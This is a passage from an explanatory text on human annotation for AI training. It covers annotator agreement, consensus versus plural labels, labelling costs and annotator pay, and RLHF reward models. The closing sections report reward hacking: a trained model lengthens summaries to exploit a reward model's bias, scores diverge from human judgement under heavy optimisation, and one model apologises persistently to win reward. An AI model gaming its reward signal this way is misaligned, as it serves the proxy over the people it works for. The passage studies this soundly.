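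They agree on 170 comments, or 85%. But each judge flags only 10% of comments, so if they had flagged comments at random they would still have agreed 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as the comparison of OpenAI's two summarisation projects, in which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

The low kappa reflects a real problem, since the judges agreed on only 5 of the 35 comments that either of them flagged. However, kappa also depends heavily on how common each answer is. If both judges had flagged half of the comments and still agreed on 85%, kappa would have been 0.70. Comparing kappas between datasets is therefore risky unless each answer is about as common in one dataset as in the other.

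Neither number measures accuracy. Two judges who always pick the longer memo agree perfectly, and both are wrong whenever the shorter memo is better. The equation for the researchers' accuracy has two solutions, because researchers who are each right only 16% of the time would agree with one another 73% of the time, as would researchers who are each right 84% of the time. The only reason to choose 84% is a belief, not drawn from the data, that the people who wrote the standard usually apply it correctly.

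Labels can be useful even when agreement between judges is low. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on a question where both answers are equally common, and their mistakes are independent. Any two judges then agree 58% of the time, for a kappa of 0.16, but a majority of 25 judges is right 98% of the time.

### A consensus that most judges did not choose

All of this arithmetic assumes that a question has one right answer. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, asked people which emotions the writers of 58,009 Reddit comments had expressed. Judges could choose one or more of 27 emotions, or "neutral". One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, lists what its five judges chose:

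- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

For training, Demszky and colleagues kept a label only if at least two judges had chosen it. Approval was the only such label for this comment, so it became the correct answer even though three of the five judges hadn't picked it. Each comment first went to three judges. Two more judged it only if no two of the first three had chosen the same label, as happened here.

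At least two judges chose the same label for 94% of the comments in the dataset, and at least three did for 31%. Most comments had only three judges, so all three had to agree for those comments to count towards the 31%.

The five answers don't really contradict one another, because someone who has waited since September can be relieved, grateful and excited at once. Judges also had instructions to choose only emotions they were reasonably confident about, so leaving out approval isn't the same as denying it. Nobody could settle the matter, because only the comment's writer knew what it expressed, and the writer wasn't one of the judges.

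Demszky and colleagues trained a language model on the consensus labels. It scored 0.46 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. Kucharski used the raw data to score the human judges in the same way, and the model matched the consensus better than 87% of them did. The model had learned from labels that followed the two-judge rule, while the judges were only reporting what they saw in each comment, so this result doesn't mean that it read emotions better than they did.

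Sometimes the right answer is defined as the output of a rule. Kucharski's example is LIBOR, an interest rate defined as an average of estimates from banks. A trader who predicted that average was right, whatever any individual bank believed. This reasoning doesn't apply to the emotions in Reddit comments, because a vote of strangers doesn't define an emotion.

It doesn't apply to medicine either, but for a different reason. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile describe 13 radiologists who diagnosed 427 images. None agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases, and Cabitza and colleagues complain that the majority represented the group poorly. But a diagnosis is supposed to be correct, not to represent the radiologists. If 13 independent radiologists are each right 85% of the time, their majority is right on nearly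 every image, and each disagrees with it about 15% of the time because of mistakes that the vote is meant to remove.

### Finding out where disagreement comes from

Judges may disagree because the items are hard, the judges are careless or their interpretations differ. Chew and colleagues built their measurement equation to separate these causes, and they propose a test of whether a dataset behaves as if there were one shared truth.

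The test needs people to assess each other's labels. In the dataset of 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues analysed, each of the four judges had written an explanation with every label. Two months later the same four people went through the pooled labels and explanations, without knowing whose they were, and said whether each one made sense. A typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. The verdicts varied for four reasons:

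| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the verdict | 1.16 | 49% |
| Which sentence pair it was | 0.94 | 40% |
| The match between labeller and verdict-giver | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who gave the label | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that their data favour individual truths over one shared truth, but the dataset looks more like a mixture of the two. If there is one shared truth, they expect the sentence pair to matter far more than anything else, whereas if people have their own truths, they expect it to matter far less than the labeller and the match between labeller and verdict-giver. In the data, the sentence pair accounts for four times as much variance as the match, and the labeller accounts for almost none. The largest source of variance is that some people were stricter than others, but a strict marker and a lenient one can still agree about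 which answers are better. The estimates are rough because the dataset covers only four people.

Chew and colleagues interpret the 10% cautiously. Two people may accept each other's explanations because they rely on the same shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences, or because they learned the task from the same examples.

Another of their results is better evidence that people read the sentences differently. They called a sentence pair ambiguous if the judges accepted more than one label for it. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous pairs, partly because of how they defined ambiguity. But the odds that judges later rejected their own label were about a third lower on those pairs. Carelessness wouldn't make people readier to stand by their answers on the items where they differed more from others.

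The remedy for disagreement depends on its source. If some items confuse everyone, the developer should rewrite the question or the guidelines and test them on the awkward cases. If judges consistently differ in their tendencies, the developer can screen and train them to apply one standard, or recruit a wider range of people if the aim is to collect their own views. Lapses are errors whichever kind of truth the developer wants, and shorter sessions and a random order of items help limit them. Chew and colleagues also recommend collecting repeated judgements, which is the simplest way to tell a lapse from an opinion.

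### The case against consensus

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling from seven conferences and concluded that the search for a single correct answer is itself a mistake (*The Consensus Trap*). They start from the fact that people interpret a text through their own experience. In one study they cite, Chicago residents marked more of their neighbours' tweets as aggressive than student annotators did. When groups disagree like this, a majority vote gives the item the label chosen by whichever group has the most judges. Statistical methods such as Dawid–Skene can make this worse, because they treat a judge as a "noisy sensor" and record a consistent minority view as a high error rate.

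Munir and colleagues add that some of the agreement isn't genuine. Workers who fear losing their pay try to guess what the client wants, so they may all choose the same label only because they guessed alike. Developers then test the model against the majority's labels, so they can't tell how badly it serves everyone else.

The voting arithmetic supports the central step. Suppose that 30% of a population finds a joke offensive and a developer picks judges from that population at random. The view that the joke is offensive wins 21.6% of the time with three judges and 1.7% of the time with 25, as in the column for misleading memos. A larger panel therefore removes a minority view as efficiently as random error. The votes look the same in both cases, even though the minority was right about the memos and nobody is wrong about the joke.

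It is harder to say how often this matters. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. On a large platform, that would be many decisions.

Their argument is strongest for questions such as what counts as an insult, and much weaker for questions of fact. They mention medical datasets in which a hospital's logo on the image served as a clue to the diagnosis. Using the logo this way is a mistake from every perspective, and a better reference judgement would fix it, but a wider range of opinions would not. Low pay and fear of rejection are a problem for both kinds of question, because they can lead workers to guess what the client wants instead of reporting a fact or their own opinion.

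Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, make a narrower case that is easier to accept. They studied 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A large, varied crowd and a company's safety experts had both labelled the conversations. Where the two groups differed, Wang and colleagues don't assume that the crowd was wrong, because the experts know the company's policy while the crowd knows what people like themselves find harmful. Pushing the crowd towards the experts' answers would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate about harm.

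Keeping every judge's answer postpones the decision until later in the process, but somebody still has to make it. A moderator either removes a post or leaves it up, a chatbot sends one answer, and a company that tests two models releases one of them. Even the simulated juries that Munir and colleagues favour require someone to choose the jurors.

Cabitza and colleagues favour keeping disagreement in the data but acknowledge the practical difficulties. It takes more judges and training methods that standard tools may not provide, and it makes a model harder to test because there is no single right answer. They distinguish a weak and a strong version of their position. In the weak version, developers collect many views and then settle on one label, so they still have a single answer to test against. The strong version keeps all the views through training and testing.

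However, the reply doesn't justify the usual practice, which is to take a vote among whoever signed up for the work. The result goes into the dataset as the correct answer, even though nobody chose whose judgement should count. A developer who has to decide can instead state openly whose judgement counts and why.

### Four ways to use the answers

Suppose ten judges have read a comment, and six call it acceptable and four call it offensive. A developer has at least four options:

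| Method | What the model learns from | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Acceptable" | Facts, when judges err independently | The other four answers disappear |
| Label distribution | 60% acceptable, 40% offensive | Opinions in a population | Needs many judges per item; counts slips as opinions |
| Separate models by group | One answer for each group or judge | Stable differences between known groups | Little data for each; someone must choose the group |
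| Discussion | Whatever the judges settle on | Misread items and unclear standards | Some people give way to others |

The label distribution is easy to use in training. The simplest way, described by Cabitza and colleagues, is to copy the comment ten times in the training data and label six copies acceptable and four offensive. Measuring the distribution is harder. With ten judges, a share of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, so the true share could easily be below half. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 judges for a yes-or-no question. Mistaken clicks also distort the result. If everyone finds a comment acceptable but one click in ten is a mistake, the model will learn that a tenth of people are offended.

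To preserve who gave which answer, researchers can train one model per group, or a single model that predicts each judge's answer, and then combine the predictions for any jury they like. But they soon run short of data. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which tested alternatives to the majority label, used 54,263 of the GoEmotions comments. The 82 judges had labelled about 2,400 comments each on average, or 4% of the total, and some had labelled far fewer. Pooling judges by age, sex or race gives each model more to learn from, but Munir and colleagues warn that such categories are poor stand-ins for what people have lived through. Members of the same group also disagree, and a model that predicts the group's majority answer hides that disagreement, just as the overall majority label does.

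Discussion can change people's answers. The researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Someone who overlooked a sentence in the post will usually change their mind when a colleague points to it, whereas voting leaves each person's answer as it was. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and argue that only discussion among local experts can resolve it, because the meaning of a phrase may depend on events that outsiders don't know about.

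Still, 95% agreement after a conversation doesn't mean 95% accuracy, because people may give way to whoever is senior or most persistent. Cabitza and colleagues point out that a group debate can intimidate those with a minority view. They also cite a study in which experts identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed on more than half of the cases, and group deliberation didn't remove all of the disagreement. Asking everyone to answer alone first at least preserves a record of what they thought before the discussion.

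That record of individual answers is worth keeping under any of the four methods, because a developer can compute a majority from the answers but can't recover them from a majority. Demszky and colleagues published every judge's ratings for all 58,009 comments, including some 4,000 on which the judges didn't agree. Kucharski needed those ratings to find that most judges of the September comment hadn't chosen its official emotion.

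## Working out what the judgements cost

Paying three judges to assess every item costs three times as much as paying one, and their pay is only part of the total cost. Developers also have to recruit and train the judges, write and test instructions, review the answers and settle disagreements. Researchers spend time on the work too, other work has to wait for the labels, and a new version of the model may need new labels.

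### What goes on the bill

*LexPilot* (2026), a test of how well chatbots question people who want legal advice, reports in detail what its human labour cost. Sixteen undergraduates wrote 800 questions that a client might ask, working five hours each at $7 an hour, for $560. Two people with master's degrees in law then worked 49 hours each at $15 an hour, for $1,470.

| What the two experts did | Hours each |
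|---|---|
| Reviewed the students' 800 questions | 15 |
| Wrote example questions for an AI model to imitate | 7 |
| Checked and corrected the finished test cases | 12 |
| Scored 300 answers to check an AI judge | 5 |
| Checked the replies of a simulated client | 10 |

The experts therefore accounted for 72% of the $2,030 total, and spent most of their time checking what students or AI models had produced. The total leaves out the researchers' own time.

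Checking also took up about two-fifths of the work on *ORCA* (2026), a test of how well models translate data-science code. A small item took 20 minutes to prepare and 15 to verify, and a large one took an hour and a half to prepare and an hour to verify. The whole project needed about 1,400 hours at $24 an hour, or roughly $33,600.

Researchers who do the labelling themselves often treat it as free. Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated the cost for their survey of labelling practices. Twelve academics, from professors to master's students, read papers for the survey, and their time cost about €6,300 at the standard rates of Germany's main research funder.

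Training annotators can cost more than the labelling itself. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), Cen, Li and colleagues recruited mainly film-makers and other video professionals to correct AI-written descriptions of short videos. More than 600 people applied, about 20 went on to correct descriptions, and about 8 of those became reviewers. A newcomer typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on the project's exams. Cen and colleagues call this training their largest single cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

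Labelling can cause delays that don't appear on an invoice. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching for text and images across academic subjects, each annotator labelled about 50 questions at ten minutes each, or a little over eight hours' work. The labelling and checking still took three months. The researchers had advised annotators to do no more than ten questions a day, to keep the workload manageable. Anyone who needs labels before the next training run has to plan for how long the whole process takes.

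Delays in labelling do more harm when people label while the model is learning. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels sometimes clustered on a narrow range of behaviour. The Hopper robot made irregular progress because one contractor didn't follow the usual schedule.

Labels also go out of date. Christiano and colleagues tried training agents using only labels collected at the start, with the synthetic oracle as judge. On Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on and on. The early labels described a beginner's play and gave little guidance about what a better player should do. The developer therefore has to keep buying labels as the model improves, though not always at the same pace. In the main experiments, the rate of labelling halved each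 time the length of training doubled.

### How prices have moved

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 Atari experiments, human judgement cost about as much as computing. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels for a game took five hours. At the US minimum wage, that is about $36, or 0.7 cents a label, though the contractors may have earned more. A day's training on a rented machine cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

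Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data took thousands of hours of judging. Comparing two clips takes a few seconds, but comparing two summaries requires reading both and the original post.

By 2026 the business had grown much larger. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Lora Kelley, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to the company. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises The Information's report on a Mercor financial document, which gives revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year. About 91% of that came from companies that build general-purpose AI models. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

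Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. Two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day, so the two reports are roughly consistent. At that share, if an expert earns $150 an hour, the developer pays $225.

Hourly rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays the rates Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements. *MedFabric* (2026), which tests whether models can spot invented medical details, reports what three people with biomedical training were paid. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure for cancer specialists.

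| Judge | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | $7 | *LexPilot* |
| Annotators matched to their university subject | $7, adjusted by about 10% for quality | *MRMR* |
| Holders of a master's degree in law | $15 | *LexPilot* |
| Data scientists with 5 to 10 years' experience | $24 | *ORCA* |
| People with biomedical training, in the US | $50 | *MedFabric* |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
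| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Oncologists | up to $500 | Unell and colleagues |

The bottom of this range is close to the minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. The top is far higher because developers now buy work that only specialists can do, so it would be misleading to say the price of a label has risen. Pay also depends on location. The two legal experts who earned $15 an hour had studied at Chinese universities and were working on Chinese civil cases.

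The top rates aren't typical of Mercor's contractors either. Dividing $4 million a day among 30,000 people gives about $133 each. An attorney on $400 an hour would earn that in 20 minutes, and someone on $50 an hour in under three hours. Most contractors must therefore work short days or earn much less than the advertisements for lawyers suggest.

### What $40,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $40,000 to spend on comparing pairs of answers and wants to know which answer is better in as many pairs as possible. Each judgement takes four minutes. Non-experts cost $20 an hour and experts cost $150. These rates are invented, but four minutes is realistic. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) allowed students four minutes to label narratives in each of 488 documents, and paid them about €18.30 an hour.

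A judge labels 15 pairs an hour, so a non-expert label costs $1.33 and an expert label costs $10. The budget covers three non-expert labels on each of 10,000 pairs, or one expert label on each of 4,000.

Assume that the expert is right 92% of the time and each non-expert 80%. If the non-experts' errors are random, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. The developer can then choose between 10,000 labels that are nearly as good as the expert's and 4,000 from the expert. For a test of which model wins more often, a rough way to compare the two is to ask how many perfect labels each set is worth:

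value = n × (2A − 1)²

Here n is the number of pairs and A is the accuracy of the final label. The formula assumes that the contest is close, that errors are equally likely in either direction and that the developer knows A. The non-experts' labels are worth 10,000 × 0.792², or about 6,270 perfect ones, and the expert's are worth 4,000 × 0.84², or about 2,820. The expert would be the better buy only if each non-expert's accuracy fell below about 69%.

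Now suppose the non-experts tend to make the same mistakes. Each is right only 30% of the time on the fifth of pairs where the worse answer sounds more convincing, and 92.5% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 80%, so testing them individually would give the same result as before.

| | Three non-experts, random errors | Three non-experts, shared error | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
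| Pairs labelled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Right labels | 8,960 | 8,304 | 3,680 |
| Wrong labels | 1,040 | 1,696 | 320 |
| Right labels on the misleading fifth | 1,792 | 432 | 736 |
| Wrong labels on the misleading fifth | 208 | 1,568 | 64 |

The non-experts supply more than twice as many right labels as the expert, but on the misleading pairs their wrong labels outnumber the right ones by almost four to one. A model trained on those labels would learn to write convincing but wrong answers. Raising the budget to $400,000 would buy ten times as many labels, with the same proportion of errors. The expert is the better choice if the misleading pairs matter, as they would in medical advice. The non-experts' larger set may still be worth having if a wrong answer does little harm.

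The developer can find out whether the non-experts' errors are random or shared by spending a tenth of the money on expert labels. Labeling 400 of the pairs this way costs $4,000, which leaves enough for three non-expert labels on each of 9,000 pairs. If the errors are random, the non-experts' majority would be wrong on about 42 of the 400 pairs, and only about 8 of those would be misleading pairs. If the non-experts share the error, their majority would be wrong on about 68, of which about 63 would be misleading pairs. The expert makes some mistakes too, but a difference that large would still be detectable.

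The full job takes non-experts 2,000 hours and experts 267. Paid training slightly reduces the number of pairs the budget covers. Training 50 non-experts for five hours each costs $5,000, which means 1,250 fewer pairs. Training five experts for two hours each costs $1,500, which means 150 fewer pairs.

### Spending less on the same result

Buying three labels for every pair may itself be wasteful. The same $40,000 would buy one non-expert label on 30,000 pairs. Whether that is better depends on what it costs to obtain a pair in the first place. Short chatbot replies cost almost nothing, but a pair of legal memos based on a realistic case might need a lawyer to write the case. With random errors and the same formula, the values are:

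| Labels per pair | Accuracy of the final label | Value if pairs are free | Value if each pair costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10,800 | 2,270 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 6,270 | 2,790 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 4,690 | 2,680 |

It is best to label each pair once if pairs are free, and three times if they cost $5 each. Repeated labels are also worth paying for when every answer has to be right, as in a test set that other researchers will use, or when the developer wants to study disagreement.

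Another way to save is to let cheaper judges handle the easy items and send only the hard ones to experts. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three graduate students each judged the same 1,128 recordings to decide whether AI agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. All three agreed on 75% of the recordings, and two senior researchers examined the other 282 together. Including a later recheck of the hardest cases, the work still took about 800 hours to produce 1,019 final verdicts, or 47 minutes each.

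Disagreement between judges is an imperfect guide to which items are hard. In the example with the shared error, three non-experts split on 63% of the misleading pairs, but on 34% they all choose the wrong answer, so no expert sees those pairs. If an expert settles every split, the average cost per pair is $6.93 and the budget covers about 5,780 pairs. The final labels are right on 61% of the misleading pairs, up from 22% for the non-experts alone but well below the expert's 92%. Also sending the expert a random sample of the unanimous pairs would reveal some of the errors the non-experts share.

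Developers can also try to choose the items from which they will learn most, often through active learning, which picks those on which the model is most uncertain. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which copies of their reward model disagreed, a method they called a "crude approximation" to estimating how useful each answer would be. It sometimes did worse than random choice. A likely explanation is that the pairs that produce disagreement can be unusual and teach the model little about ordinary behaviour. Confused judges can't be the cause, since the labels in those tests came from the synthetic oracle.

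Unell and colleagues chose items for a different purpose, to measure how closely an AI judge agrees with people. Several other AI models first score every item, which is cheap, and the method calculates the judge's overall agreement with them. It then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one whose agreement is closest to the overall figure. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy, and in a medical example it saved $1,041.67. It works only if a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

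Fewer labels don't always mean less work. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews programs that outline objects in images while a person corrects them, and warns against treating the number of corrections as a measure of effort. In one study, a person who corrected the program's outlines as it learned had to draw 167 objects by hand, compared with 663 without that help, but the count leaves out the time spent inspecting outlines that were already right. Timings are better evidence, though they can also be incomplete. A physician who outlined hearts on CT scans took 122 seconds each for the last ten with a program's help, against 421 seconds without it, but the timer left out pauses of 20 seconds or more. The items that are hardest for a model may also take people longest, so a developer should time the judges before deciding that a selection method saves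 money.

### What the work costs the judges

Some of the costs fall on the people who do the judging. Most are contractors, and they can lose their income for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. After a cyberattack in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and 茄子 reports that the work had not resumed by July. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from one kind of customer, so it can't easily offer contractors other projects when a large client leaves.

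Pay may also depend on other people's judgements. Cen and colleagues paid annotators $30 for correcting the descriptions of ten videos, or $12 an hour at their average of 15 minutes a video. Annotators lost $5, $10 or $15 if their accuracy fell to set levels, and gained $5 if it reached 90% on every task. Reviewers earned between $15 and $35 for the same ten videos, with higher pay when the annotator's work was less accurate. The two payments added up to $50, so each dollar an annotator lost went to the reviewer who found the mistakes. This gave reviewers a reason to look carefully, but also to find fault. Cen and colleagues let annotators appeal, made random checks on reviewers and suspended those who repeatedly got things wrong.

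Workers are monitored this closely because a developer can't use labels that nobody has checked. But Munir and colleagues warn that fear of losing pay can lead workers to guess what the client wants.

Secrecy makes annotators more likely to guess. Josh Dzieza reported for The Verge and New York Magazine in 2023 that companies repeatedly warned annotators not to tell anyone about their jobs, and hid clients and projects behind code names. Companies have commercial reasons to conceal what they are building, but an annotator who doesn't know a label's purpose has a harder time deciding doubtful cases and can't refuse a project on principle. Research projects can be more open. The *MedFabric* organisers explained the task and the labels' intended use to each annotator on a call before work began.

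The most distressing work has been some of the worst paid. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide, which OpenAI needed to build a filter for ChatGPT. Their employer, Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour. The four workers TIME interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama answered that workers could see trained therapists individually or in groups, and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and managers. On these figures, the workers received at most 16% of what Sama charged, compared with about two-thirds at Mercor, whose contractors mostly do very different work.

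Professionals may also be training their own replacements. Kelley describes Mercor's contractors as helping to make their own jobs, and those of their colleagues, obsolete. Mercor's chief executive is much more optimistic. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says that the company has created "a new category of work" with more than five million experts in its network, and that AI agents will open up new ways to apply human expertise. Foody also announces in the post that investors have valued the company at $20 billion.

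Both accounts may be partly right. A lawyer who accepts $400 an hour presumably prefers it to the alternatives, and may reason that the models will improve with or without their help. But five million is a poor measure of how much work there is, since Mercor was paying 30,000 people each day in the summer, or 0.6% of that number.

The new work may not last either. Some researchers expect simulated software, in which AI agents can practise a task and see whether they succeeded, to replace human feedback for some purposes. In July 2026 Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, a company that builds such simulations.

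## Training a model on the judgements

Training a language model takes far more judgements than a developer could buy. In each main training run by Stiennon and colleagues, the model wrote a million summaries, and every one needed a score. Scoring them at a minute each would take one person more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem with agents that practise for hundreds or thousands of hours.

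Both teams used their human judgements to train a reward model, which then scored everything else. Christiano and colleagues' judges saw less than 1% of what the agents did, and the team estimated that the reward model cut the need for human judgement by a factor of about a thousand. The drawback is that the language model learns from predictions of what people would say, so if those predictions are consistently wrong in some way, training will teach the language model to exploit the error.

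### The training loop

Stiennon and colleagues repeated the usual steps of RLHF in a loop. For each Reddit post, they gathered summaries from the current language model, earlier versions of it and the person who wrote the post, and judges compared the summaries in pairs. They made the reward model from a language model that could already summarise, changing it to output a single number and training it to predict the judges' choices. They then trained the language model to get higher scores from the reward model, and sampled new summaries from the improved model to start again.

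The team repeated this process several times, without a fixed plan for which models to sample from. Its first reward model learned from 10,790 comparisons and its last from 64,832, which included all the earlier ones. Most batches also contained some comparisons between the starting model's summaries and human ones. The team could use these to check whether the judges' standards were drifting, and the verdicts stayed about the same over time.

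The researchers wanted as many comparisons as possible, so they usually bought only one label for each, even though a vote of three was more accurate. The reward model performed better when its training data included the judges' low-confidence answers, and excluding the judges who agreed least with the researchers did not improve it.

The method worked well on summaries. Judges preferred summaries from a fairly small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

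### From choices to scores

A comparison records which output won, but training needs a number for each output. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues' formula for video clips is a version of it, and for two single outputs it can be written as

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A gap of 1 again means a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often each will win.

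Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

To fit the scores, developers look for those that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising a loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(the choice the judge made)

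Suppose A scores 2 points more than B. The loss is 0.13 if the judge chose A and 2.13 if the judge chose B. If 88 judges out of 100 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 2. A wider gap would reduce the combined loss for the 88 a little and increase it by more for the other 12. But most pairs have only one label, so the reward model has to learn the right gap from many similar pairs.

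### Careless answers and flipped labels

When the gap is large, the formula makes the judge almost certain to choose the better output, with a 99.995% chance at a gap of 10. But people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, and a single slip at that gap would add 10 to the loss, about as much as 14 comparisons where the formula gives even odds. Training would then distort other scores to reduce the loss from that one mistake.

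This is why Christiano and colleagues assumed random answers 10% of the time. Half of those answers favour each clip, so the corrected probability is

P(corrected) = 0.9 × P + 0.05

It can never go above 95% or below 5%, and one slip can add at most 3 to the loss.

If someone flips 20% of the labels at random and the developer doesn't correct for it, the reward model will learn too small a gap. When 88% of judges would choose A, the data will show 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73%, and the model will learn a gap of about 1 instead of 2.

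| Gap with clean labels | Share choosing A | Share after 20% of labels flip | Gap after 20% of labels flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

A stays ahead in every row, and would as long as fewer than half of the labels were flipped. With unlimited data, the reward model would therefore still put every pair in the right order. Flipped labels shrink the gaps but not the sampling error, so with limited data the model puts more pairs in the wrong order. 100 labels with 20 random flips are about as useful as 36 clean ones for telling apart two closely matched outputs.

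This reasoning applies only to random flips. If judges share an error, such as favouring the longer answer, the reward model will learn it.

### What the reward model learns

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and tested how often each agreed with judges on comparisons it hadn't seen. Doubling the data raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, so the 56,000 extra labels raised accuracy by about 3.3 points. Another 3.3 points would take 448,000 more labels.

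There may have been little left to gain, because one of the larger models was close to the accuracy of a single human judge. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with judges 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement among the judges themselves. It was also sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped people's roles in the summaries, it scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

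The reward model's main weakness was a bias towards longer summaries, which the researchers found by asking judges to improve existing ones. When the improved version was longer, the reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When it was shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time, while people preferred it 76.2% of the time. (These figures are from the paper's appendix; the main text gives 62.6% and 76.4% for the shorter versions.) The bias is easy to miss in ordinary data, where a longer summary is often better because it covers more of the post.

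The language model learned to write longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate people. After the researchers adjusted for length, judges still preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than before the adjustment.

The reward models also made some odder mistakes. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. A smaller reward model scored the altered summaries higher than the originals about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time.

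The choice of comparisons also affects a reward model's accuracy. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' data. One set contained the pairs judges agreed on most, and another contained the pairs they agreed on least, including one that split 22 judges evenly. The low-agreement set produced the least accurate reward model, and a set with a spread of easy and hard pairs produced the most accurate.

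The spread did worse than the high-agreement set on factual consistency, however. When Gooding and Mansoor compared the scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, the correlation for factual consistency was 0.22 with the spread and 0.72 with the high-agreement set. For relevance, it was 0.69 with the spread and 0.46 with the high-agreement set. A developer who mainly cares about facts could therefore choose the wrong reward model by looking only at overall accuracy.

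Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model might separate terrible answers from decent ones but give almost the same score to all the answers a particular language model is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training is then very slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can improve the language model faster. The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained, since a reward model may give widely spread scores to one model's answers and similar scores to another's.

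This may be part of why tests of reward models predict performance better for some uses than for others. Scores on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) were good at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but results in RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

### Over-optimisation

Training a language model too hard against a reward model can make its outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several language models against one of their earlier reward models, some lightly and some very hard, and asked judges to compare the results with human summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but judges preferred the summaries less often. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences.

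This happens because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of summary that judges have compared. Training favours whatever scores highest, including anything the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

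The standard precaution is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

training reward = r(x, y) − β × ln(π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x))

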